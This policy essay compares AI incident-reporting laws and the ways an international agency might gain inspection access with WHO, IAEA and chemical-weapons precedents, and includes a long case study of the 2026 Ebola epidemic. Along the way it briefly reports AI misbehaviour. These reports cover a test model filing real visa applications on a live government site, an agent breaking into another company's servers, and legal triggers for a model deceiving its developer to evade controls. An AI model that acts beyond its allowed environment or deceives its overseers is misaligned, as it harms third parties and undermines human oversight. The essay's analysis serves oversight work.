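*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits. This is broadly true, although some companies already have legal duties to report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the European and Californian definitions of an incident. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and *State AI Safety Laws* (KPMG, 2026) covers the three American states that have legislated.

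| Rule | Who reports to whom | Main triggers | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Sidhu and colleagues |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, graduated limits for other harms | Zhang and colleagues |
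| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days | KPMG |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers, to a state office | As in California | 72 hours | KPMG |
| Illinois's AI Safety Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers, to the emergency management agency and the attorney general | Largely as in California | 72 hours | KPMG |

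All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that report goes to the police or a public safety agency. In Europe, Article 55 requires only that incidents be reported "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out. The voluntary code sets the number of days. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 may cover little before then.

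None of these rules names an international body as a recipient. The AI Office comes closest, because it acts for 27 countries. There is no set procedure for sharing a report filed in California with any foreign government. Under the IHR, a country has at most three days to send an urgent report to WHO, while a frontier developer in California has 15 days to send most reports to the state government.

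The reporting triggers are a bigger weakness than the deadlines. The IHR require a state party to report an event that *may* become an international emergency, and a single case of smallpox is enough. Most of the AI triggers require someone to have suffered harm already. SB 53 covers the theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that this fails in practice because the developer can see that someone has copied its weights but usually cannot see what the thief does with them. SB 53 makes one clear exception, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must still happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially raise catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

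California officials said the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026). OpenAI did notify the EU. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. An agency that relied on national laws for its reports would have the same gaps in coverage.

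SB 53 also treats each incident separately. Gomez and colleagues cite the chatbot Grok, which generated about 6,700 sexualised deepfakes an hour at its peak. No single image would meet a threshold for severe harm. EU rules for banks, by contrast, require firms to add together computer failures that share a root cause.

The US government may add a federal rule. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a process (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The detailed practices that federal agencies published that month are voluntary.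 A single federal office would at least give an international agency a contact in the United States. China's emergency guidelines for generative AI define four levels of severity, but Zhang and colleagues describe them as guidance for companies, and they do not provide for sending reports abroad.

### Who should report

If the agency copied the IHR, governments would be responsible for reporting incidents. They can check a company's account, add their own intelligence and remove details that would help an attacker. But each step also gives them a chance to delay or withhold the report, and many health focal points need clearance from other ministries before they can notify WHO.

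Direct reports from companies would be faster. Under the EU's Digital Omnibus, some providers now report straight to the AI Office instead of going through member states, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). But EU members had already accepted a common regulator, and the United States and China would be unlikely to let their companies send a foreign body details of unpatched software flaws. As a compromise, a company could report to its own government, which would have 24 hours to forward the report or tell the agency that it was withholding one. The government could still keep the contents secret, but the agency would know that something had happened and could start asking questions.

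Company reporting fails when no company controls the AI system. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang (2026) cite this work in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* to argue for independent reporting on open models and AI agents. A duty to report also does not help much if companies are not looking for incidents. Matias and Zhang note that after the Hugging Face break-in, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

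Staff and outside researchers can fill some of these gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. SB 53 protects employees who take concerns to the authorities and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. According to KPMG, however, the law's "covered employees" are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Li Wenliang was an eye doctor with no responsibility for outbreaks, and an engineer who happens to notice something odd in the logs could likewise fall outside that definition. An international agency should accept reports from anyone at a company, including contractors.

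The California and Illinois laws also provide a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents. The drawback is that this can bring in a large volume of unreliable reports, because most outsiders cannot tell a dangerous failure from an ordinary bug, and some will have a grudge or a competing product. WHO has the same problem with rumours and treats them as leads to verify. An AI agency could do the same if it had enough technical staff, but it would have to protect its sources, because a detailed tip from inside a small safety team can easily reveal who wrote it.

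### What to reward and what to count

The case for shielding companies that report promptly is that companies learn to keep quiet if they are punished for reporting. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, who found problems with every approach: punitive systems discourage disclosure, purely mandatory ones produce thin reports written for compliance, and voluntary ones miss serious harms. The concern about voluntary systems is plausible. Several leading developers have a voluntary agreement to share information on threats and vulnerabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement.

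Companies that report incidents currently have modest legal protection. Under the EU's code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the company can still be sued. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes shielding developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, and GovAI recommends piloting such safe harbours.

Legal protection for companies that report AI incidents could have limits like those in aviation. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI version could stop regulators from using a promptly filed report as evidence against the company that filed it, while leaving victims free to sue over the harm. The protection should lapse if the report is late or leaves out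 important facts. Otherwise a careless company could escape penalties by filing a minimal report. Participating governments would also have to recognise the protection in their own courts, or a report that protected a company in one country could lead to a penalty in another.

The size of the fines also matters. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law defines a large frontier developer as one with revenue above $500 million a year, and such a company might reasonably fear the publicity more than the fine. The EU maximum is harder to ignore. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts it at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

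Keeping incident reports confidential is a cheaper way to encourage companies to file them. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and New York will too, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Confidentiality spares the company some embarrassment but also keeps the details from other developers whose systems have the same flaw. An agency could send them a technical warning that leaves out the company's name, though many readers would guess it because there are so few frontier developers.

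Near misses are the most valuable incidents to report and the hardest to define. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting these reports in AI, although other high-risk industries routinely collect them. Ortega (2025) proposes a definition in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Before releasing a model, a company would write out its argument that the model does not threaten national security. It would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened a claim in that argument. This would catch warnings before anyone is hurt, but a company that claimed very little would have little to report, so a regulator would have to review the argument first. Ortega also limits the scheme to models already released to the public, so it would not cover the Hugging Face break-in or the visa applications, which both came from models still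 being tested. GovAI would include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

Reports of every near miss would overwhelm a small agency. The Future Society recommends mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary ones for near misses. That is probably too weak for the worst near misses, such as the theft of model weights or a model escaping its developer's control, because companies would most want to keep those quiet. The IHR offer a better pattern, with a short list of diseases that countries must always report and a general test for everything else. An AI rule could list a few events that companies must report whether or not anyone is harmed, and leave lesser near misses to voluntary reporting.

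Deadlines for reporting an incident can be short if the first report is brief. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that two EU cybersecurity laws require an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. One of them generally also requires a final report within a month. The first message need only describe what the company has seen and what it has shut down. That would suit AI incidents, because finding the cause may take weeks.

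Open-source monitoring is a useful check on all the other channels because no company or ministry can block it. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor already collects press reports of harm, and the AI Incident Database also takes submissions from the public. Both depend largely on someone outside the company noticing harm, so they will seldom provide the first warning of a theft or an escape. An agency could also watch security advisories and public code repositories, where traces of an intrusion may appear before any news story. In 2005, WHO gained both this kind of scanning and the right to ask a government about a rumour and expect a reply within a day. The people who run the AI databases have no such right, so companies can ignore their questions.

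## Checking a report on site and publishing the result

WHO can ask a government about a rumour, but it has no right to check the answer on site. In January 2020, the lack of this right probably caused more delay than the late notification did.

### Nineteen days to Wuhan

WHO's regional office first asked China for information on 1 January 2020 and got a briefing two days later, but WHO's first mission did not reach Wuhan until 20 January. The Independent Panel's chronology shows that much happened in between.

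| Date | WHO's contact with China | What emerged |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 January | | Chinese scientists isolate the virus and develop a test for it. |
| 11 January | Second briefing | The genome becomes public. |
| 13 January | | Thailand confirms the first case outside China. |
| 15 January | The two sides agree on a visit to Wuhan. | |
| 16 January | Third briefing, with a fuller list of cases | Japan reports a case. |
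| 20–21 January | First WHO mission to Wuhan | On the 20th, Chinese experts confirm on television that the virus spreads between people and has infected health workers. |

On 12 January WHO published China's statements that there had been no new cases since 3 January, no infected health workers and no clear evidence of spread between people. A visitor with free access to Wuhan's hospitals could have tested all three. WHO's staff knew how much they depended on China for information. In recordings of internal meetings that the Associated Press later obtained, WHO's representative in China complained that Beijing was passing on information 15 minutes before state television broadcast it.

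Access to Wuhan would not have guaranteed the right answer. Beijing had already sent two teams of national experts there, and neither had publicly confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. A third team, led by Zhong Nanshan, went on 18 January and announced that it was two days later. An early WHO mission might have done no better than the first two teams, especially if its hosts had chosen which hospitals it visited.

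The rules on publication were looser than critics often suggest. The IHR generally bar WHO from passing a government's confidential report to other countries without that government's agreement, but there are exceptions, for instance once WHO has declared an emergency or confirmed that the disease has crossed a border. In those cases WHO must consult the government before sharing the report but does not need its consent. Thailand's case arguably met the second condition on 13 January. By then WHO's main problem was that it had few facts of its own to publish.

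### What became of the Panel's two remedies

The Panel wanted WHO to be able to publish without a government's approval and to send experts at short notice. The experts would have access to sites in every country and to samples of the pathogen, and would hold standing multi-entry visas. The Panel noted that WHO had no system for authorising missions in advance, so each one could require long negotiations after the outbreak had begun.

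Under the existing IHR, if a government turns down WHO's offer to help assess an outbreak, WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the risk justifies it, taking the government's views into account. In January 2022 the United States proposed requiring WHO to share it after 48 hours. The 2024 amendments do not contain that deadline. The Center for Global Development's *The Good, Bad, Ugly, and Lame of the New International Health Regulations* objects that the amended text still restricts what WHO can tell other countries. It predicts that governments with the means will build their own surveillance networks instead of relying on WHO. The paper leaves out the exceptions to those restrictions, but it is right that the amendments barely changed the balance between confidentiality and disclosure.

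The access proposal fared worse. The amended IHR still allow WHO only to offer support for an on-site assessment, and they include no provision for standing visas. An early draft of the Pandemic Agreement would have required countries to give WHO teams rapid access to outbreak areas. The version governments adopted in 2025 has no such requirement, and it states that nothing in it allows WHO's secretariat to direct a country's laws or policies.

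Sovereignty was the most public reason for this caution. Opponents in several countries claimed that WHO would gain the power to impose lockdowns, which no draft proposed, and negotiators wrote that disclaimer partly to answer them. The United States cited its sovereignty when it rejected the amendments, although an earlier administration had wanted stronger disclosure rules than the amendments contained. In 2021, China had refused a second phase of research on its territory into the virus's origins, so it was unlikely to support surprise visits.

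Poorer countries had a different complaint. In May 2022 African governments objected to rushing the American proposals through ahead of wider reforms. The Center for Global Development traces such objections to a grievance that rich countries demanded data in the name of solidarity, then were slow to share vaccines and imposed travel bans on the countries that had reported. An AI agency would meet the same resistance if countries outside the United States and China had to open their data centres and got nothing in return.

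### Inspectors who do have a right to enter

Governments have accepted intrusive inspection for nuclear material and chemical weapons. The IAEA has two relevant powers, one from its standard safeguards agreements and one from the Additional Protocol, a stronger set of rules that more than 140 states have brought into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a "challenge inspection" of one another.

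| Power | Legal trigger | Notice | Record of use | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA special inspection | The IAEA judges that a state's information is inadequate. | No fixed period; the IAEA must consult the state first. | Very rare. Romania invited one in 1992. | North Korea refused one in 1993, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. |
| IAEA complementary access, under the Additional Protocol | The IAEA wants to rule out undeclared material or activity at a site, or resolve an inconsistency in what the state has declared. | 24 hours, or two hours for a building on a site that inspectors are already visiting | Routine | Iran kept inspectors out of two locations for about seven months in 2020. |
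| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Any member state suspects a violation. Three-quarters of the Executive Council can block the request within 12 hours. | 12 hours before inspectors arrive in the country, then up to 108 hours before they must get inside the site | None since the convention took effect in 1997 | No member requested one in Syria, despite repeated chemical attacks. |

Challenge inspections are the most dramatic power, but no government uses them, because demanding one means openly accusing another government and possibly revealing intelligence. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused government can claim to be innocent. Complementary access works better because the inspectorate starts it, often for a routine reason such as a discrepancy in the paperwork, and a visit implies no accusation. This way of starting visits is the most important feature for an AI agency to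 copy.

In Syria, chemical weapons inspectors negotiated access. After the attack on Douma on 7 April 2018, they took a week to reach Damascus and another week to reach the site. Their experience was close to WHO's in Wuhan, even though the Chemical Weapons Convention provides far stronger formal powers.

The Additional Protocol also shows that the Panel's visa proposal was modest. States under the Protocol must give an inspector a multiple-entry visa, valid for at least a year, within a month of a request. The IAEA's members agreed to this in 1997, after the Gulf War had exposed an Iraqi weapons programme that ran alongside the facilities inspectors were visiting. WHO's members refused the Panel's proposal even though they had just lived through a pandemic.

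One reason for the difference is which states have to accept inspection. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only from states without nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear powers it recognises accept inspection on terms they choose. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats all its members alike, but the American law that implements it lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the United States and China, and neither treaty shows that the strongest states will let international inspectors into the sites they care about most.

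### What an AI inspector would need to see

After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, set out what independent investigators would need. According to The Decoder, they would need to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour, see complete transcripts or environments from the incident, and interview staff. An international inspector would also want computing records, to check whether another copy of the system was running somewhere.

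METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would reliably remove the cause. It says this could take weeks or months, but a narrower first investigation could provide basic facts sooner. For an alarm, those facts are whether the company has stopped the system, what the system reached, and whether other companies run anything similar.

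Testing the finished product is not enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

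Companies would want to withhold much of this material to protect trade secrets and the customer conversations that logs can contain. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish. Governments take such worries seriously. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, saying it would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

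Chemical inspectors deal with trade secrets through "managed access". A host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers before the inspectors come in. The inspectors can still look at a chemical plant's tanks and pipes and take samples, but logging off the computers at an AI company would hide almost everything they had come to see.

Some computing records are easier to check discreetly. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run, but the auditor doesn't learn what it is computing. This could help reveal a hidden project, but it would not explain why an AI agent had broken into someone else's servers.

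AI inspectors have an advantage over epidemiologists because a company can preserve digital evidence exactly as it was. The IAEA puts seals and cameras in nuclear facilities so that it can tell later whether anyone has moved material. An AI agency could similarly require a company to save the logs and the version of the model involved as soon as it reports an incident, and to deposit a digital fingerprint of the files with its national regulator. Inspectors could use the fingerprint to detect later changes, and depositing it would not reveal the files' contents. Although this would not catch a company that altered the files before depositing the fingerprint, it would make it less important for inspectors to arrive within hours.

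### METR at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the best recent test of how much outsiders can learn when a company invites them in. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not an incident, but the work raised the same problems of access and publication.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 times or three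 times as fast would not be surprising.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable and may even be good for safety, since publishing the methods could speed up the whole industry. METR was allowed to say that redactions had affected its evidence, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, such as estimates of algorithmic progress. Even so, it wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

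The access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider who had seen only the public report could not have made that correction with authority.

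Anthropic could still decline individual requests after the work began. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. According to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

More access seems to bring more redaction. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, but the company redacted nothing. They had seen only an internal report, while the acceleration team had seen far more of what a competitor would want.

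In October 2026 Anthropic announced better terms for embedded METR staff. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company gave up any veto over publication, limited redactions to narrow categories fixed in advance, and let METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Yet according to the acceleration assessment, published three weeks later, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Work on the assessment had begun in August, which may explain the difference. Anthropic compared the new arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. But these examiners have legal powers, and a bank cannot cancel their check halfway through.

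### Four ways to get an inspector in

**Access by consent** largely avoids the sovereignty objection if the company's government does not object. It also lets the company protect its secrets, but companies usually withhold too much. Companies that signed the White House's voluntary accord in September 2026 have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, so some such access will exist anyway. Consent is least dependable after a serious incident, when the company's lawyers expect legal claims. A company could instead sign an access agreement in advance, with no right to withdraw during an incident, much as the Panel wanted visas ready before an outbreak.

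**Access as a condition of sale** has a firmer legal basis, because every government may decide what enters its own market. American regulators already inspect foreign drug factories and can block products from a factory that refuses inspection. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and fine a provider that does not comply. A foreign government may call this a trade barrier, but it cannot easily call it a violation of its sovereignty. Companies can protect their secrets by staying out of the market, and the condition may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Governments could set a similar condition on access to chips, but smuggling is a more obvious way around it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between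 October 2024 and May 2025.

**Inspection by national regulators** is the easiest option for the United States and China to accept, because the inspectors would be their own officials, bound by their own secrecy laws. But a country could delay sharing the findings. China's national experts were in Wuhan weeks before WHO was, and the world learned late because nothing forced China to share what they found. A national inspection would therefore need a deadline for sending the findings to the agency, and the agency would need the right to ask questions about them. Even then, a regulator might protect a company that its government regards as a national asset.

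**Confidential findings with a public summary** answer much of the trade-secret objection but do not secure access to a site, so this option must be combined with one of the others. METR tried a version of this for its first *Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public one. An international agency should not give companies that much control. It could accept redactions in a few categories fixed beforehand, write the summary itself and list what it had left out. It should never accept commercial grounds for redacting warnings about which systems are affected and how to protect them.

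The most realistic combination is for national regulators to carry out inspections, with market access as the incentive, and for the agency to control the summary. The US and Chinese governments might still refuse to send full findings to a foreign body. The agency should then at least be able to publish a notice that it asked for access on a certain date and did not receive it. The notice would reveal no trade secrets and would not require anyone to cross a border. It could offend a government whose cooperation the agency needs, and WHO and METR have both had reason to worry about losing access. The agency's rules should therefore make the notice automatic after a fixed number of days, so that its head does not have to choose between staying silent and making an accusation.

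## Declaring an emergency in time

Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the threat of influenza in 2009 and of waiting months too long to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014. Margaret Chan was Director-General both times and applied the same rules. An AI agency would face the same problem whenever it had a worrying report and only some of the facts.

### What counts as an emergency

The IHR contain two tests. A government must notify WHO if it answers yes to two of the four questions about serious impact, unusualness, international spread and travel or trade restrictions. The Director-General then applies the definition of a PHEIC, which requires an extraordinary event, a danger to other countries through the spread of disease, and a potential need for a coordinated international response. Before deciding, the Director-General must consider the four questions again, along with the affected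 country's information, the Emergency Committee's advice and the scientific evidence.

The definition contains no numbers. The word "potentially" supports an early declaration, but "extraordinary" gives a cautious committee grounds to wait until the situation is plainly terrible. The definition also leaves out severity, so a mild disease that spreads everywhere can qualify.

The 2024 amendments added a higher level, the pandemic emergency. This is a PHEIC in which a communicable disease meets four further conditions:

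- It is spreading widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is overwhelming their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and better coordinated international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The words "high risk" let the Director-General act on a forecast. But the amendments attach almost no separate duties to the higher level, so its main use is to tell governments how serious WHO thinks the situation is.

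### Four declarations compared

| Event | First signal to WHO | PHEIC declared | Days between | Later criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 12 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 13 | Alarmism, and advisers' undisclosed ties to drug companies |
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | Months too late |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | About a week too late, after a split in the committee |
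| Bundibugyo Ebola | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 | Missed warnings before the declaration |

The 2009 declaration met the definition because the virus reached almost every country. But the virus killed far fewer people than governments had prepared for, and France cancelled 50 million of the 94 million vaccine doses it had ordered. In 2010 the *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that scientists who had helped to write WHO's pandemic guidance had taken money from companies that made influenza drugs. WHO had also kept the names of its Emergency Committee members secret until the emergency ended. Fineberg's review found no malfeasance, but it criticised WHO for the secrecy and for having no consistent way to describe a pandemic's severity.

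In 2014 WHO made the opposite mistake and declared the Ebola emergency too late. Emails obtained by the Associated Press show that staff discussed a declaration in early June, two months before Chan made one. They worried that it would anger the affected governments and damage their economies. By the time she declared the emergency, countries had reported about 1,700 cases and more than 900 deaths. Stocking's panel called the delay unjustifiable. The accusations over influenza may have made Chan more cautious, but the concerns in the emails were more immediate reasons for the delay.

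The committee on COVID-19 met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was divided on both days. Some members thought it too early to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which they called "restrictive and binary", and the committee asked WHO to look into an intermediate level of alert. Tedros, WHO's Director-General, could legally have declared a PHEIC without the committee's support, as he later did for mpox. He waited until the committee met again on 30 January and supported a declaration. After the declaration, most governments did little in February.

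All these intervals start when WHO first heard of an outbreak, so they leave out the time the disease had already been spreading unnoticed. This makes the 2026 declaration look faster than it was.

### The Ebola epidemic of 2026

Bundibugyo virus is a rare species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment. Its first two known outbreaks were in Uganda in 2007 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in 2012. The third, in 2026, was the first major test of the amended IHR.

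Between 9 March and 22 April, a surveillance programme at Boston University picked up four clusters of illness resembling haemorrhagic fever in DRC, Burundi and South Sudan that may have been warnings. Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026) report in *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* that investigators responded each time, but early tests were negative and nobody publicly reported a cause. They do not claim that any of the four belonged to the later epidemic. They add that the region often has unexplained clusters, and that the one in DRC's Ituri province was unusual only because the cases kept growing. An official who declared an emergency over every such cluster would nearly always have been wrong.

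The deaths of four health workers within four days in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining town in Ituri, should have stood out more. Mukesh Kapila's *DRC's Ebola Lessons* (2026) dates these deaths to April and calls them the classic sign of a haemorrhagic fever. Malaria and typhoid are common in Ituri, but they rarely kill the staff who treat patients.

WHO received an alert about Mongbwalu on 5 May. An outbreak notice from WHO (2026) describes the next ten days. A provincial laboratory tested 20 samples for Ebola and found nothing because its standard test does not detect the Bundibugyo species, as Bhadelia and colleagues explain. A rapid response team investigated in depth on 13 May, and the national laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed the virus on 15 May. By then officials had counted 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths. Uganda confirmed a case in its capital, Kampala, that same day and a second, apparently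 unconnected case the next day. Both patients had come from DRC.

Tedros declared a PHEIC early on 17 May. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives his reasons under the three parts of the definition. The event was extraordinary partly because so little was known about it. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak than had been detected. The cases in Kampala showed that the disease had spread internationally, and finding the true extent of the outbreak required international help. Tedros treated uncertainty as a reason to act, whereas in January 2020 it had been an argument for waiting.

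Tedros declared the PHEIC before convening an Emergency Committee, which he said no Director-General had done before (WHO, 2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him. The rule that allowed this predates the 2024 amendments. If the affected governments agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General needs the committee's views only on what to recommend. If they still disagree with the Director-General after 48 hours, the committee must first advise on the declaration itself. DRC and Uganda cooperated, so Tedros could declare the emergency at once. Under a similar rule, an AI agency would declare emergencies faster in countries that cooperate than in countries that want to hide an incident.

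Tedros also decided that the epidemic was not a pandemic emergency, and the committee agreed. The declaration gave no reasons. WHO then rated the risk as high in the region but low globally, which probably explains the decision. But a new level of alarm will mean little to governments unless WHO explains why it has or has not used it.

#### One alarm, two outcomes

Uganda stopped its outbreak quickly. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) dates the first infected arrival to 8 May. A community leader alerted a senior health official on 14 May, and by 16 May the government had completed seven standard early actions, such as investigation and laboratory confirmation. Uganda had 20 confirmed cases by 8 July, 15 of them imported, and detected no new cases after 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency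 Committee* (2026).

The review is partly a health ministry's assessment of its own work, and Uganda's task was easier because most of its cases were imported. Uganda had also received informal notice of suspected cases in Ituri. Still, the case count is strong evidence that Uganda responded well. The review attributes much of this success to nearly two decades of investment in laboratories, emergency centres and trained staff. Uganda finished its early actions the day before WHO declared the PHEIC, so the declaration cannot have prompted them.

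The same declaration covered DRC, where the outbreak became a catastrophe. Tedros told the Emergency Committee on 17 November that the country had passed 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths in 67 health zones (WHO, 2026). Deaths passed 6,000 by the end of the month (Euronews, *Ebola outbreak kills more than 6,000 in DR Congo*, 2026). Only the West African epidemic was larger. Kenya and Nigeria also had confirmed cases, but WHO found no new ones in either country in mid-November (*Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). The PHEIC was still in force at the end of November.

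Researchers disagree about why the epidemic grew so large. One explanation is that the response began too late to catch up. Bhadelia and colleagues cite genetic evidence suggesting that the virus spread for at least six weeks before the laboratory confirmed it, and some models put the start in February. In mid-May, Imperial College London's *Imperial researchers estimate scale of Ebola outbreak in DRC* (2026) already reported that the outbreak was likely larger than the official count.

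WHO puts more weight on violence. By November it had verified 81 attacks on health care since the epidemic began, according to Xinhua's *WHO warns DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains "concerning" as violence disrupts response* (2026). One armed attack on 5 November killed 66 civilians, and health workers lost track of more than 1,000 people who had been exposed to the virus. Kapila doubts that conflict explains most of the failure. He cites research on the 2018–2020 Ebola epidemic in the same region that found only a modest correlation between fighting and transmission, and he asks why WHO's offices did not react more strongly to the alert of 5 May. He concedes that the available data cannot separate the causes.

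A third explanation for the delay is the cut in foreign aid. *Ebola Containment in Central and West Africa* (del Olmo Suárez-Llanos, García-Vaz and Diago Navarro, 2026) reports that the US development agency, USAID, gave DRC about $1.2 billion in fiscal 2024 and $715 million in fiscal 2025, with only $67 million in the final quarter. It argues that the cuts weakened the surveillance that would have caught the virus early, which the US State Department denies. The paper's best evidence is the 2012 outbreak, when the same virus caused 59 cases in the same country. It calls the comparison the closest thing to a controlled experiment, but two outbreaks 14 years apart and in different places differ in much more than funding. The paper acknowledges that the timing of the cuts does not prove they caused the delay.

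Late detection, whatever its cause, probably best explains the epidemic's first months, but violence is a better explanation for the later months. By November, DRC had more than two dozen laboratories working on the epidemic, up from two, and was still finding 400 to 500 new cases a week.

The timing of the declaration explains very little of the failure. Of the 12 days between the alert and the PHEIC, ten were spent identifying the disease and two deciding to declare the emergency. Once the alarm came, the United States, the EU and the African Union committed roughly $1.9 billion within about six weeks, by del Olmo Suárez-Llanos and colleagues' count. An AI agency with an excellent procedure for declaring emergencies could fail in the same way if its technical staff took ten days to identify the problem.

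#### Is a declaration already a failure?

The Independent Panel went further in October 2026 with a report on mpox, *Hiding in Plain Sight*. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Helen Clark called preventable health emergencies "a sign of failure" at the launch. Mpox had circulated in Central and West Africa for more than 50 years but attracted little attention until it spread abroad. WHO declared a PHEIC in 2022. Wealthy countries vaccinated their own people, but DRC, where the disease was worst, had no vaccine. By 2023 cases were rising there and a new variant was spreading through sexual contact. WHO declared a second PHEIC in August 2024.

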